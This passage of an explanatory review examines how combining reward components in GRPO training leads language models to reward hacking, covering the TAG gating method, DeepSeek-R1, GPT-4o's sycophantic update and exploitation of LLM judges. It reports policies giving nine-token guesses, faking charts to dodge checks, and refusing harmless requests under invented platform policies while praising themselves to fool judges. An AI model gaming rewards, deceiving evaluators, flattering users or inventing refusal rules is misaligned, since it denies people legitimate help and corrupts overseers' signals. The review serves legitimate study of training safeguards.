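| Guess | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 1.10 |
| Real attempt | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% | 1.01 |

A real attempt is correct 91% of the time and a guess only 10%. But the guess has the higher average reward, because it always earns at least one point.

In general, let η be the chance of earning both rewards, which is the same for the two behaviours. If a real attempt does not earn both, it still has a chance ρ of being correct. The guess then leads by

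(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × reward for satisfying one component

The theorem covers every aggregation rule that is symmetric (swapping the two scores doesn't change the result) and that gives a positive reward for satisfying one component and at least as much for satisfying both. Under such a rule, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update leads to a policy that always guesses, whatever the initial policy. This is because GRPO never gives a response a lower advantage for having a higher reward, so the guess also has the higher average advantage.

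The change can take a long time. Li and colleagues simulated the example in the table, starting with 45% real attempts, 5% guesses and 50% useless responses. Real attempts became more common at first, so a short training run could have looked successful, but guesses then replaced them, reaching 99% of responses after about 10,000 updates.

Whether guessing counts as reward hacking depends on what the developers want. If they care only about correctness, it counts whenever ρ is above zero. If they also value brevity, it counts only when ρ times the value of correctness exceeds the value of brevity. If they actually value the two equally, guessing is the better policy by their standards, so it isn't reward hacking.

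The model also assumes that guesses and real attempts have the same fixed chance of earning both rewards, so the policy cannot learn a third behaviour that is reliably correct and short. The theorem therefore shows that the policy favours the easy reward when it has to choose between guessing and making a real attempt, but real models can sometimes learn to satisfy both components.

The theorem also does not cover some aggregation rules. Taking the minimum gives no reward for satisfying only one component, a Lagrange multiplier changes the weights during training, and separate normalisation calculates advantages without first combining each response's rewards into one. For these methods, the evidence comes mainly from the experiments.

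### Giving credit only for correct answers

Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG) treats one component as trusted and pays for the others only if a response satisfies it. For other components with scores a₁, a₂ and so on, the formula is

reward = trusted score × (1 + λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + …) / (1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

where each λ sets the size of a bonus. Li and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main experiments. With correctness as the trusted component and brevity as the other, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. They proved that in their model this reward leads to real attempts from any starting point, for any positive λ, as long as a real attempt has some chance of being correct.

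Liu and colleagues had already used a special case of the formula in January 2026, a gate that counts brevity only for correct answers. With one added component and λ at 1, the formula is half the sum of correctness and this gated brevity score, and the factor of one half has no effect in GRPO. When Liu and colleagues trained with the gate, correctness fell only slightly at first and then recovered. Li and colleagues added the proof and a way to choose the trusted component.

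They tested TAG by training models on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with an added reward for responses under 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The first column of results is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

| Reward | At least one of four correct | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
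| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

All four other ways of combining the rewards produced nine-token guesses. Li and colleagues give an example from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where the problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The model trained only for correctness worked out the answer, 4, in 205 tokens, while the model trained on the sum of the rewards replied only with a boxed 1.

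TAG lowered accuracy by about 5 points compared with training only for correctness, but it cut the average length by 44%. Its results did not depend much on λ. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% for λ from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31% for correctness only and 12% for the sum.

### Why the other methods failed

The same nine-token guesses had different causes under different rules. Under the sum, guessing earned more reward. On a single attempt, the policy trained on the sum was correct 20.7% of the time and always short, for an average total reward of 1.21. TAG's policy was correct 43.8% of the time and short 70.5% of the time, for an average total of 1.14.

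By contrast, TAG's policy would have scored higher under the minimum than the policy trained on the minimum. The minimum rewards only responses that are both correct and short, which TAG's policy produced 33% of the time and the other policy 21%. The untrained model almost never gave such responses, so the minimum provided few successes to learn from. Guessing was probably the easiest way to get more of them, and after that the policy stopped exploring longer solutions.

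The run with the Lagrange multiplier is even better evidence of lock-in. Li and colleagues required half of all responses to be short and let the multiplier set the weight on brevity. Once more than half were short, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the rest of training rewarded only correctness. The policy kept guessing anyway, because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, and by then almost all its samples were guesses.

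The constraint protected brevity, the easy component, so this is not the fairest test of constrained training. A developer worried about losing correctness would more naturally require a minimum level of correctness and maximise brevity subject to that, but Li and colleagues did not report that version.

Two changes to the training algorithm didn't help either. Training on the summed reward still failed when the researchers removed the division by the standard deviation, with a score of 0.212. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 made no clear difference, while a weight of 1 stopped the policy from learning much. The researchers tried no weights between these values and used no KL penalty in the other runs, so an intermediate weight might have delayed or prevented the collapse.

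The experiment also had a tight limit of 512 tokens per response. The untrained model averaged 497, so it probably ran out of space on most problems, and guessing therefore gave more correct answers than the untrained model did. Training on the sum did less damage to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a brevity threshold of 512. Its response length collapsed early, then recovered and fluctuated. The model finished with 57.9% accuracy, compared with 66.3% when trained with TAG and 70.8% when trained on correctness only.

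Results on Llama models were also mixed. When trained on the summed reward with a 128-token threshold, Llama-3.2-3B ended up guessing, but Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason briefly and kept an accuracy of between 55% and 62%. On the 8B model, TAG reached 63% and the Lagrange multiplier stayed above 60%. All three methods fell well short of the 77% from training only for correctness. Liu and colleagues' runs with a 4,000-token limit lost some correctness without collapsing completely, so the risk of collapse seems to grow as the added reward conflicts more with the main task.

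### Fast programs and negative answers

Li and colleagues ran three other tests, and in two of them the added reward was deliberately flawed. One of these two tests rewarded any response whose final answer was negative, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The other rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The third test rewarded programs that finished within 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs could do. The table again shows the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

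| Added reward | Model | Untrained | Correctness only | Sum | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.355 |
| Under 60 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| Under 3 ms (flawed) | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.335 |
| Under 3 ms (flawed) | Qwen3-4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.585 |
| Negative answer (flawed) | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.494 |
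| Negative answer (flawed) | Qwen3-4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |

Li and colleagues call all these failures multi-reward hacking. But only the brevity and 60-millisecond tests use components that a developer might reasonably choose, so only they are evidence of aggregation-induced reward hacking. The tests with flawed rewards show how well a gate limits the effect of a bad component. TAG did so very well, since its policies gave negative answers no more often than policies trained only for correctness.

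Even the 60-millisecond reward had a flaw. The slowest test, which used a large input, ran only if a program had passed all the earlier tests, so a wrong program could skip the hardest part of the speed measurement. In one example, the policy's program printed a constant without reading its input. Among the four tests, brevity is the clearest example of a reasonable component that caused trouble when combined with others.

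Lowering the weight on the flawed reward did not reliably prevent reward hacking. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, Qwen3-4B stayed close to normal, at 0.616, but Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040. The 30-billion-parameter model trained on the plain sum matched the correctness-only run for most of its training, then fell to 4% accuracy. A weight that looks safe on one model or early in a run may therefore fail on another model or later in the run.

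### How TAG chooses what to trust

To choose the trusted component, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each component alone for 300 steps. They then measure how far each copy has drifted from the starting model and trust the component that caused the least drift. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the policy toward behaviour that the starting model would almost never produce.

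They measure drift with KL divergence per token, using responses from the trained copy. Using the starting model's responses instead can give a much smaller value. For example, suppose half of a copy's responses follow a template that the starting model would produce once in a million times. The divergence is at least 6.2 per response when measured on the copy's responses, but it can be as low as 0.7 when measured on the starting model's responses, because they almost never contain the template.

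In all eight combinations of model and test, the correctness reward caused 2.8 to 23 times less drift than the added reward, so the method selected the right reward every time. Measuring drift in the other direction would have led to choosing brevity over correctness on Qwen3-4B.

These were easy cases, because anyone could have named correctness as the main goal without measuring drift. The method would be more useful when the choice is unclear, but low drift is weak evidence that a component deserves trust. A reward that gives every response the same score would cause no drift under GRPO, so the method would choose it. A reward for something the model already does, such as answering politely, would cause almost no drift. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with what the developers want.

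### When refusing is the easy reward

Neither study trained a model for safety, but a model can earn a safety reward by refusing as easily as it can earn the brevity reward with a short guess. The safety-only run in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* produced a model that refused 96.6% of the time.

Yao and colleagues found that ambiguous cases make reward hacking worse. In their image tests with the reward based mainly on refusal, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% on clear cases to 48.1% on ambiguous ones. The rate was often higher still among responses that the reward scored above the starting model's, so training was creating new failures. Increasing model size did not fully solve this, as the 32-billion-parameter model gave a worse response than its starting version 54.9% of the time on clear cases.

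However, the theorem does not apply directly here, because Li and colleagues' model assumes that the two behaviours are equally likely to earn both rewards. A good answer to a harmless question is both helpful and safe, while a refusal is only safe, so even a plain sum of the rewards should favour answering if the reward models score such answers correctly.

On a dangerous request, a full answer reliably earns the helpfulness reward and a refusal the safety reward. If both rewards are worth one point, neither behaviour scores higher. Li and colleagues proved that in this special case GRPO's average update moves the model entirely towards whichever behaviour was more common at the start. Equal rewards could therefore make a model that initially refuses most such requests refuse all of them, and make one that initially answers most of them answer them all.

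TAG would break the tie only if someone first chose which component to trust. The table applies TAG's formula, with λ = 1, to a risky request that also has a safe and useful answer.

| Response | Sum | TAG, safety trusted | TAG, helpfulness trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safe and useful answer | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Trusting helpfulness would reward unsafe answers more than refusals, which most developers would find unacceptable. Trusting safety ranks the responses sensibly, but the trusted component is then the easier one to satisfy. If an attempt at a safe and useful answer succeeds with probability p and is otherwise unsafe, its average reward is p. A refusal always earns 0.5, so training favours refusing until the policy succeeds more than half the time.

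Raising λ to 3 lowers the reward for a refusal to 0.25. Training would then favour attempting an answer even if almost three in four attempts were unsafe. So λ, which hardly mattered in the mathematics experiments, would determine how many unsafe answers the developers accept in exchange for fewer needless refusals.

Measuring drift might not show which reward component to trust, either, because it detects behaviour that was rare before training, and most chat models already refuse some prompts. In Li and colleagues' model, a policy that has fully adopted one behaviour has drifted by −ln(starting probability of that behaviour). Qwen3-4B refused 12.9% of the Qwen3Guard test prompts before its safety training, so always refusing would be a drift of only about 2 per response, compared with 14 for a behaviour with a starting probability of one in a million.

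AMRP would lower the weight on safety once unsafe responses became rare, a weakness it shares with the method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. Yuan and colleagues list safety training as future work and warn that adaptive weights are no substitute for safety constraints.

Another option is to choose the reward by type of prompt, as Llama 2 did. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) puts safety first on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, it considers safety, usefulness and honesty together and uses a minimum, so a safe but useless refusal cannot score well. It applies a KL penalty only on harmless prompts, to limit unwanted changes there.

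*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores. This could fail in the same way as taking the minimum did in Li and colleagues' tests, because the policy may settle on a poor shortcut if responses that do well on both are rare at first. Graded scores should make this less likely, since they let the policy improve in small steps.

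## Program checks and learned judges in large training runs

Li and colleagues knew which component to trust because a program could compare each answer with the correct one. Companies that train general assistants can check only some answers this way, because no program can check whether advice is kind or an essay is worth reading. They judge those qualities with reward models or language-model judges. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards into the same three kinds.

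### Several scores for one response, or one score for each kind of prompt

Developers use "combining rewards" to mean two designs. In one, several signals score the same response and a rule combines the scores. In the other, the signal depends on the prompt, so a math problem gets an answer check and a request for a poem gets a helpfulness score.

*CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to generate teaching materials, gives every slide two scores on the same scale:

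reward = 0.6 × visual judge's score + 0.4 × rule score

The judge is a model that scores the slide visually, while the rules measure things like colliding elements and overflowing tables. The rules went through five versions, each fixing something the policy had just learned to exploit. At one point, the policy avoided the rules about charts by faking charts with styled text. The visual judge had more than half the weight but evidently did not stop this, so a learned score will not always catch what a rule misses.

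*AgentOmnia* (2026), which trains models to carry out tasks with tools, instead sends each attempt to rule checks, a judge with a rubric, or both, depending on the task's labels. If a rule check fails to run, a language model judges the attempt. This fallback avoids losing the reward to a technical fault, but a policy might escape a strict check by making it crash.

If each prompt uses only one reward signal, the policy can't trade one reward against another within a response. For example, a friendly tone can't make up for a wrong answer if only the answer is scored. GRPO also normalises rewards separately for each prompt, so a helpfulness model with widely spread scores does not outweigh an answer check used on other prompts. The mix of prompts then balances the signals, as weights would if the rewards were added together.

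The drawback is that each response is not checked for any other quality, which probably explains the needless goodbyes in Han and colleagues' experiment. A habit learned on one kind of prompt can also spread to other kinds, as may have happened with CGPO.

### DeepSeek-R1's final stage

The Chinese company DeepSeek used both designs when it trained its reasoning model R1. According to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward in the last stage of reinforcement learning was

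reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

This looks like a sum of everything, but the reasoning and general rewards apply to different prompts.

| Prompt | Score for the content | Added to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding or logic | Program check of the answer | Format, language |
| General, from the helpfulness set | Helpfulness model | Format, language |
| General, from the safety set | Safety model | Format, language |

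The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek added it because an earlier model had mixed Chinese and English. In a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent and slightly lowered coding performance.

The format and language rewards are easy to earn, like the format and length rewards in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. If each component were worth one point, a wrong answer could still earn two of the three points. This probably did less harm in R1 because responses could run to 32,768 tokens and no component rewarded brevity, so the rewards did not favor giving up on a problem to save space.

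The helpfulness and safety models never score responses to the same prompt, so a response to a risky prompt earns no reward for being useful. Llama 2's rule for tagged prompts had the same weakness. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, so that it interferes less with the reasoning, while the safety model scores the reasoning too.

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models on reasoning prompts, because its developers had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. The last stage included general prompts and their preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues warn that more steps with these rewards "may lead to reward hacking".

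The evidence for reward hacking is a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, got worse. This evidence is indirect, since coding ability could also have faded as training shifted towards conversation. Human ratings of the high-scoring responses would have separated the two explanations.

The KL penalty probably gave little protection. Its weight was only 0.001, and in the previous stage DeepSeek had replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. A penalty like this slows the policy's drift but does not limit how far it can go, so the main safeguard was stopping training early.

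Even so, the last stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses, from 62.1% to 87.6%, and on the similar ArenaHard from 75.6% to 92.3%. Accuracy on AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The ArenaHard result may be inflated, because DeepSeek had used that benchmark's prompt format to label the helpfulness model's training data. More convincingly, a week after its release, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models.

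The safety results were less impressive. Guo and colleagues describe R1's safety without external filters as moderate and similar to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a problem with a preference signal. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

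The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company believes this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping flattery in check. It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

Adding a reward component can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight stays the same. Under Ichihara and colleagues' formula, adding a second, uncorrelated reward with the same standard deviation lowers the first reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage from 1 to 0.71. OpenAI did not publish its algorithm or reward weights, so this only illustrates how the dilution could have happened.

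The two posts show that OpenAI added the reward and that the updated model was much more flattering. OpenAI blames the combination of changes in the update, but calls this explanation an early assessment. It is unclear from the posts how much the new reward contributed, because the update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data, and the company did not report results for a version with only the new reward removed.

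The earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals OpenAI uses to train its models, so the update may have changed the role of ratings rather than introduced them. If the ratings rewarded flattery, that reward component was itself flawed, and the episode is not a pure case of aggregation-induced reward hacking.

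OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they shared the new reward's bias. The company had tried the model on a small group of users and looked at measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which are a poor way to detect a model that has learned to earn them. It had no evaluation for flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

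### Three open-weight models from 2026

More recent technical reports describe several ways to keep program checks and learned scores apart.

| Model | Tasks with checkable answers | Other tasks | How the abilities come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Tests and judges that pass or fail a response | Rules, reward models and language-model judges | Successive stages, then distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and tests | The policy itself, grading with rubrics | Distillation of more than ten specialists |
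| Keye-VL-2.0 | A judge model that checks the answer and the reasoning | Separate training on preferences | Separate kinds of reinforcement learning |

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gives the clearest reasons for mixing signals on general tasks. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Ordinary reward models give steadier scores than language-model judges but are easier to exploit. The developers say that blending the signals offsets these weaknesses, but they don't report how they combine the scores or how each signal performs alone. They also call basic correctness a prerequisite for friendliness and style, which would suit a gate on correctness better than a sum of all the scores.

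GLM-5's developers noticed that training only on model-written responses led to verbose and formulaic prose, so they added responses written by human experts as examples of good style. These examples give the policy a reference that does not depend on any judge's scores.

DeepSeek dropped ordinary reward models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). On tasks that are hard to check, the policy grades responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its other abilities. DeepSeek says this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human labels. As with other policies that judge themselves, the risk is that the policy misses its own errors when grading.

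The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes a "verifiable" reward that comes from a language model instead of a program. This judge has 72 billion parameters and checks the format, the final answer, the reasoning and the agreement with a reference solution. A known correct answer makes checking easier, but the judge can still make mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit.

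### Policies that deceive their judges

Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both expect language-model judges to resist exploitation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, score responses from 0 to 9 and treated its scores as the standard of quality. They then trained smaller judges to imitate those scores and trained policies against the smaller judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

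Every policy trained against a judge that scored immediately ended up severely reward hacking. Its own judge gave it higher and higher scores while gpt-oss-120b gave it lower ones. Larger judges delayed the problem, but neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written for each prompt prevented it.

With judges that reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores also rose, but when the researchers read the responses of a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it was refusing harmless requests. It claimed that the request violated a platform policy, which it had invented, and added a comment praising its own refusal. They saw the same strategy throughout the roughly 100 examples they inspected.

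The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the section with hard prompts, but another policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2%. This second policy made up extra requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

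Testing a judge on a fixed set of responses would not have revealed these differences. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 and 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet training with the larger judge led to ordinary reward hacking, while training with the smaller one led to responses that deceived gpt-oss-120b as well as the judge.

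The reasoning judges had this effect only if they had first learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. They may have copied its weaknesses along with its standards, so a trick that worked on the small judge also worked on the large one. Adding warnings about such tricks to gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not help. The result may not apply to every judge, since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, and policies based on two Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard.

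The experiment used a single reward, so it does not show how a combination would have performed. A separate check for needless refusals, like those in CGPO and OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, might have caught the first strategy, unless the invented policy got past that check too. Each extra judge also requires more compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the model and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours. Comparing pairs of responses took roughly six times as long.

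### Ranking responses within the result of a check

A safer way to use a learned score is to let an exact check decide the main order and use the score only for the details. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested this on mathematics problems with a method called HERO. It sorts the responses to a prompt into those that pass an answer check and those that fail, then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each group:

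- if the response fails: −α + 2α × position
- if the response passes: 1 − β + 2β × position

Position runs from 0 for the group's lowest score to 1 for its highest. With α and β at 0.05, failing responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The table uses invented scores to compare this method with adding the reward model's score directly to the check result.

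| Response | Check | Reward model score | Plain sum | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fail | 2 | 2 | −0.05 |
| B | Fail | 6 | 6 | 0.05 |
| C | Pass | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| D | Pass | 4 | 5 | 1.05 |

The plain sum ranks the overrated wrong answer B first. Under HERO, a failing response can't score above a passing one as long as α + β < 1, however highly the reward model rates the failing response.

To find out why neither signal was enough alone, Tao and colleagues collected 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, for example because the same answer can be written in several forms.

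| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest program | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best program | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but even the best one rejected nearly a third of the correct answers. At a low threshold, the reward model accepted more of the correct answers, but also almost half of the wrong ones.

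The next table shows average accuracy after training Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems of each kind. For tests whose answers are hard to check, GPT-4o graded responses by comparing them with reference solutions.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned only) | None | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to check | Program | 58.3 | 57.1 |
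| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Program | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO did best in every comparison and had the highest averages on a second model. Replacing the reward model with one about ten times as large made little difference. These results are some of the better evidence that different kinds of signals can help each other, because each signal was tested alone as well as in combination. The researchers also report that simply blending the two signals made training unstable.

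Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from ranking failed responses. When every response to a prompt fails, a plain pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO no training signal, whereas HERO still scores some responses higher than others. However, standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels α just as it cancelled the small brevity weight. On the hardest prompts, the policy would therefore be training on the reward model alone at full strength, and could learn to exploit it.

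HERO also multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. This raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2% on 250 hard-to-check problems, a gain of about ten problems. In standard GRPO, multiplying every reward in a group by the same number has no effect, so either the researchers used a different version or the gain was chance.

The gate can also run in the opposite direction. A useless response can easily pass a check for a simple instruction, such as using exactly three paragraphs. Developers could reward following such an instruction only if a preference score is also high, much as Han and colleagues suggested for heart reactions. This relies on the learned score, so it suits style better than correctness.

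Exact checks can also improve the judge before it is used to train a policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge to fill in a form for each rubric, and rewards it if the form is valid and the entries match a reference. The judge must extract the right value from the response when a criterion has a definite answer, and assign the right amount of credit when it doesn't. The reference credit is the median from several leading models, so the judge would learn a bias that most of them share.

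### Training in stages

Developers can also avoid some conflicts by training on different rewards one after another. DeepSeek published results for each step towards R1.

| Model | Training | AIME | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with program checks only | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
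| Dev2 | Dev1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 with the mixed final stage | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

Training with program checks alone produced a model that was strong at mathematics but poor at conversation. DeepSeek's Dev1 followed instructions better but was much worse at mathematics, and reinforcement learning on reasoning recovered most of that loss. Of the 800,000 examples used to train Dev3, about 600,000 were correct reasoning responses sampled from the model after this reinforcement learning. Training on these examples let DeepSeek combine reasoning with writing and other tasks without adding their rewards together.

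The table shows what each stage added, but it doesn't include a run that used all the rewards from the start, so it can't show whether training in stages works better. The R1 stages took 41,000 GPU hours, R1-Zero took 101,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. DeepSeek puts the total cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

The main risk is that later stages erode what the model learned in earlier ones. GLM-5's developers saw this when they trained first for reasoning, then for tasks with tools and finally for general conversation. Mixing tasks within a stage was less of a problem. When they trained on mathematics, science, coding and reasoning with tools together, using pass-or-fail rewards, all four improved steadily. This may be because rewards for different kinds of correct answer conflict less with each other than rewards for correctness do with rewards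 for style.

To recover the lost skills, they finished with on-policy distillation. The policy writes a response, and a saved model from an earlier stage acts as its teacher. At each token,

advantage = ln(teacher's probability of the token / policy's probability of the token)

If the teacher gives a token a 40% probability and the policy gives it 10%, the advantage is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probabilities are reversed, the advantage is −1.39. The policy learns from every token instead of from one score at the end, so it needs only one response per prompt, compared with 32 in GLM-5's earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning.

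### Averaging or distilling specialists

Developers can also train a separate specialist model for each subject and then combine the specialists. The method that takes the least computing is to average their weights, the numbers inside the networks. This needs no further training, and developers can change the mix in minutes. But averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour, and the result can be worse than either. DeepSeek says that both averaging and mixed reinforcement learning often lower performance, though it gives no figures for this.

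For DeepSeek-V4, the company therefore replaced the mixed stage it had used in earlier models. It trained more than ten specialists, each with its own fine-tuning, prompts and rewards, and then trained one student on its own responses to minimise

w₁ × KL(student ‖ specialist 1) + w₂ × KL(student ‖ specialist 2) + …

In practice, the student learns mathematics from the mathematics specialist and programming from the coding specialist. Each kind of prompt again has one training signal, but here it is a teacher's probabilities instead of a reward. Because the student isn't trained on a sum of correctness and helpfulness scores, it can't trade one for the other on the same response. The specialists still can if their own rewards add those scores together.

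Distillation itself can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Verma cites the Qwen team, which reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the compute. But a lab has to train the teachers first, and DeepSeek trained more than ten. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so running the teachers also takes a lot of compute.

DeepSeek needed even more computation because it compared the student and teacher on every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, instead of only on the token the student had chosen. Comparing only the chosen token takes less computation, but it gives noisier updates and often makes training unstable. To make the full comparison practical, DeepSeek keeps the teachers in shared storage, loads them as needed, and saves a compact internal result from which it can recalculate the probabilities.

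*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) concerns how well the method's results generalise, and cites other work on students that learn some teachers' abilities better than others. The student also cannot independently tell a teacher's skills from its bad habits. If a teacher specialised in writing has learned to exploit its judge's flaws, distillation will reward the student for doing the same, even though that judge never scores the student.
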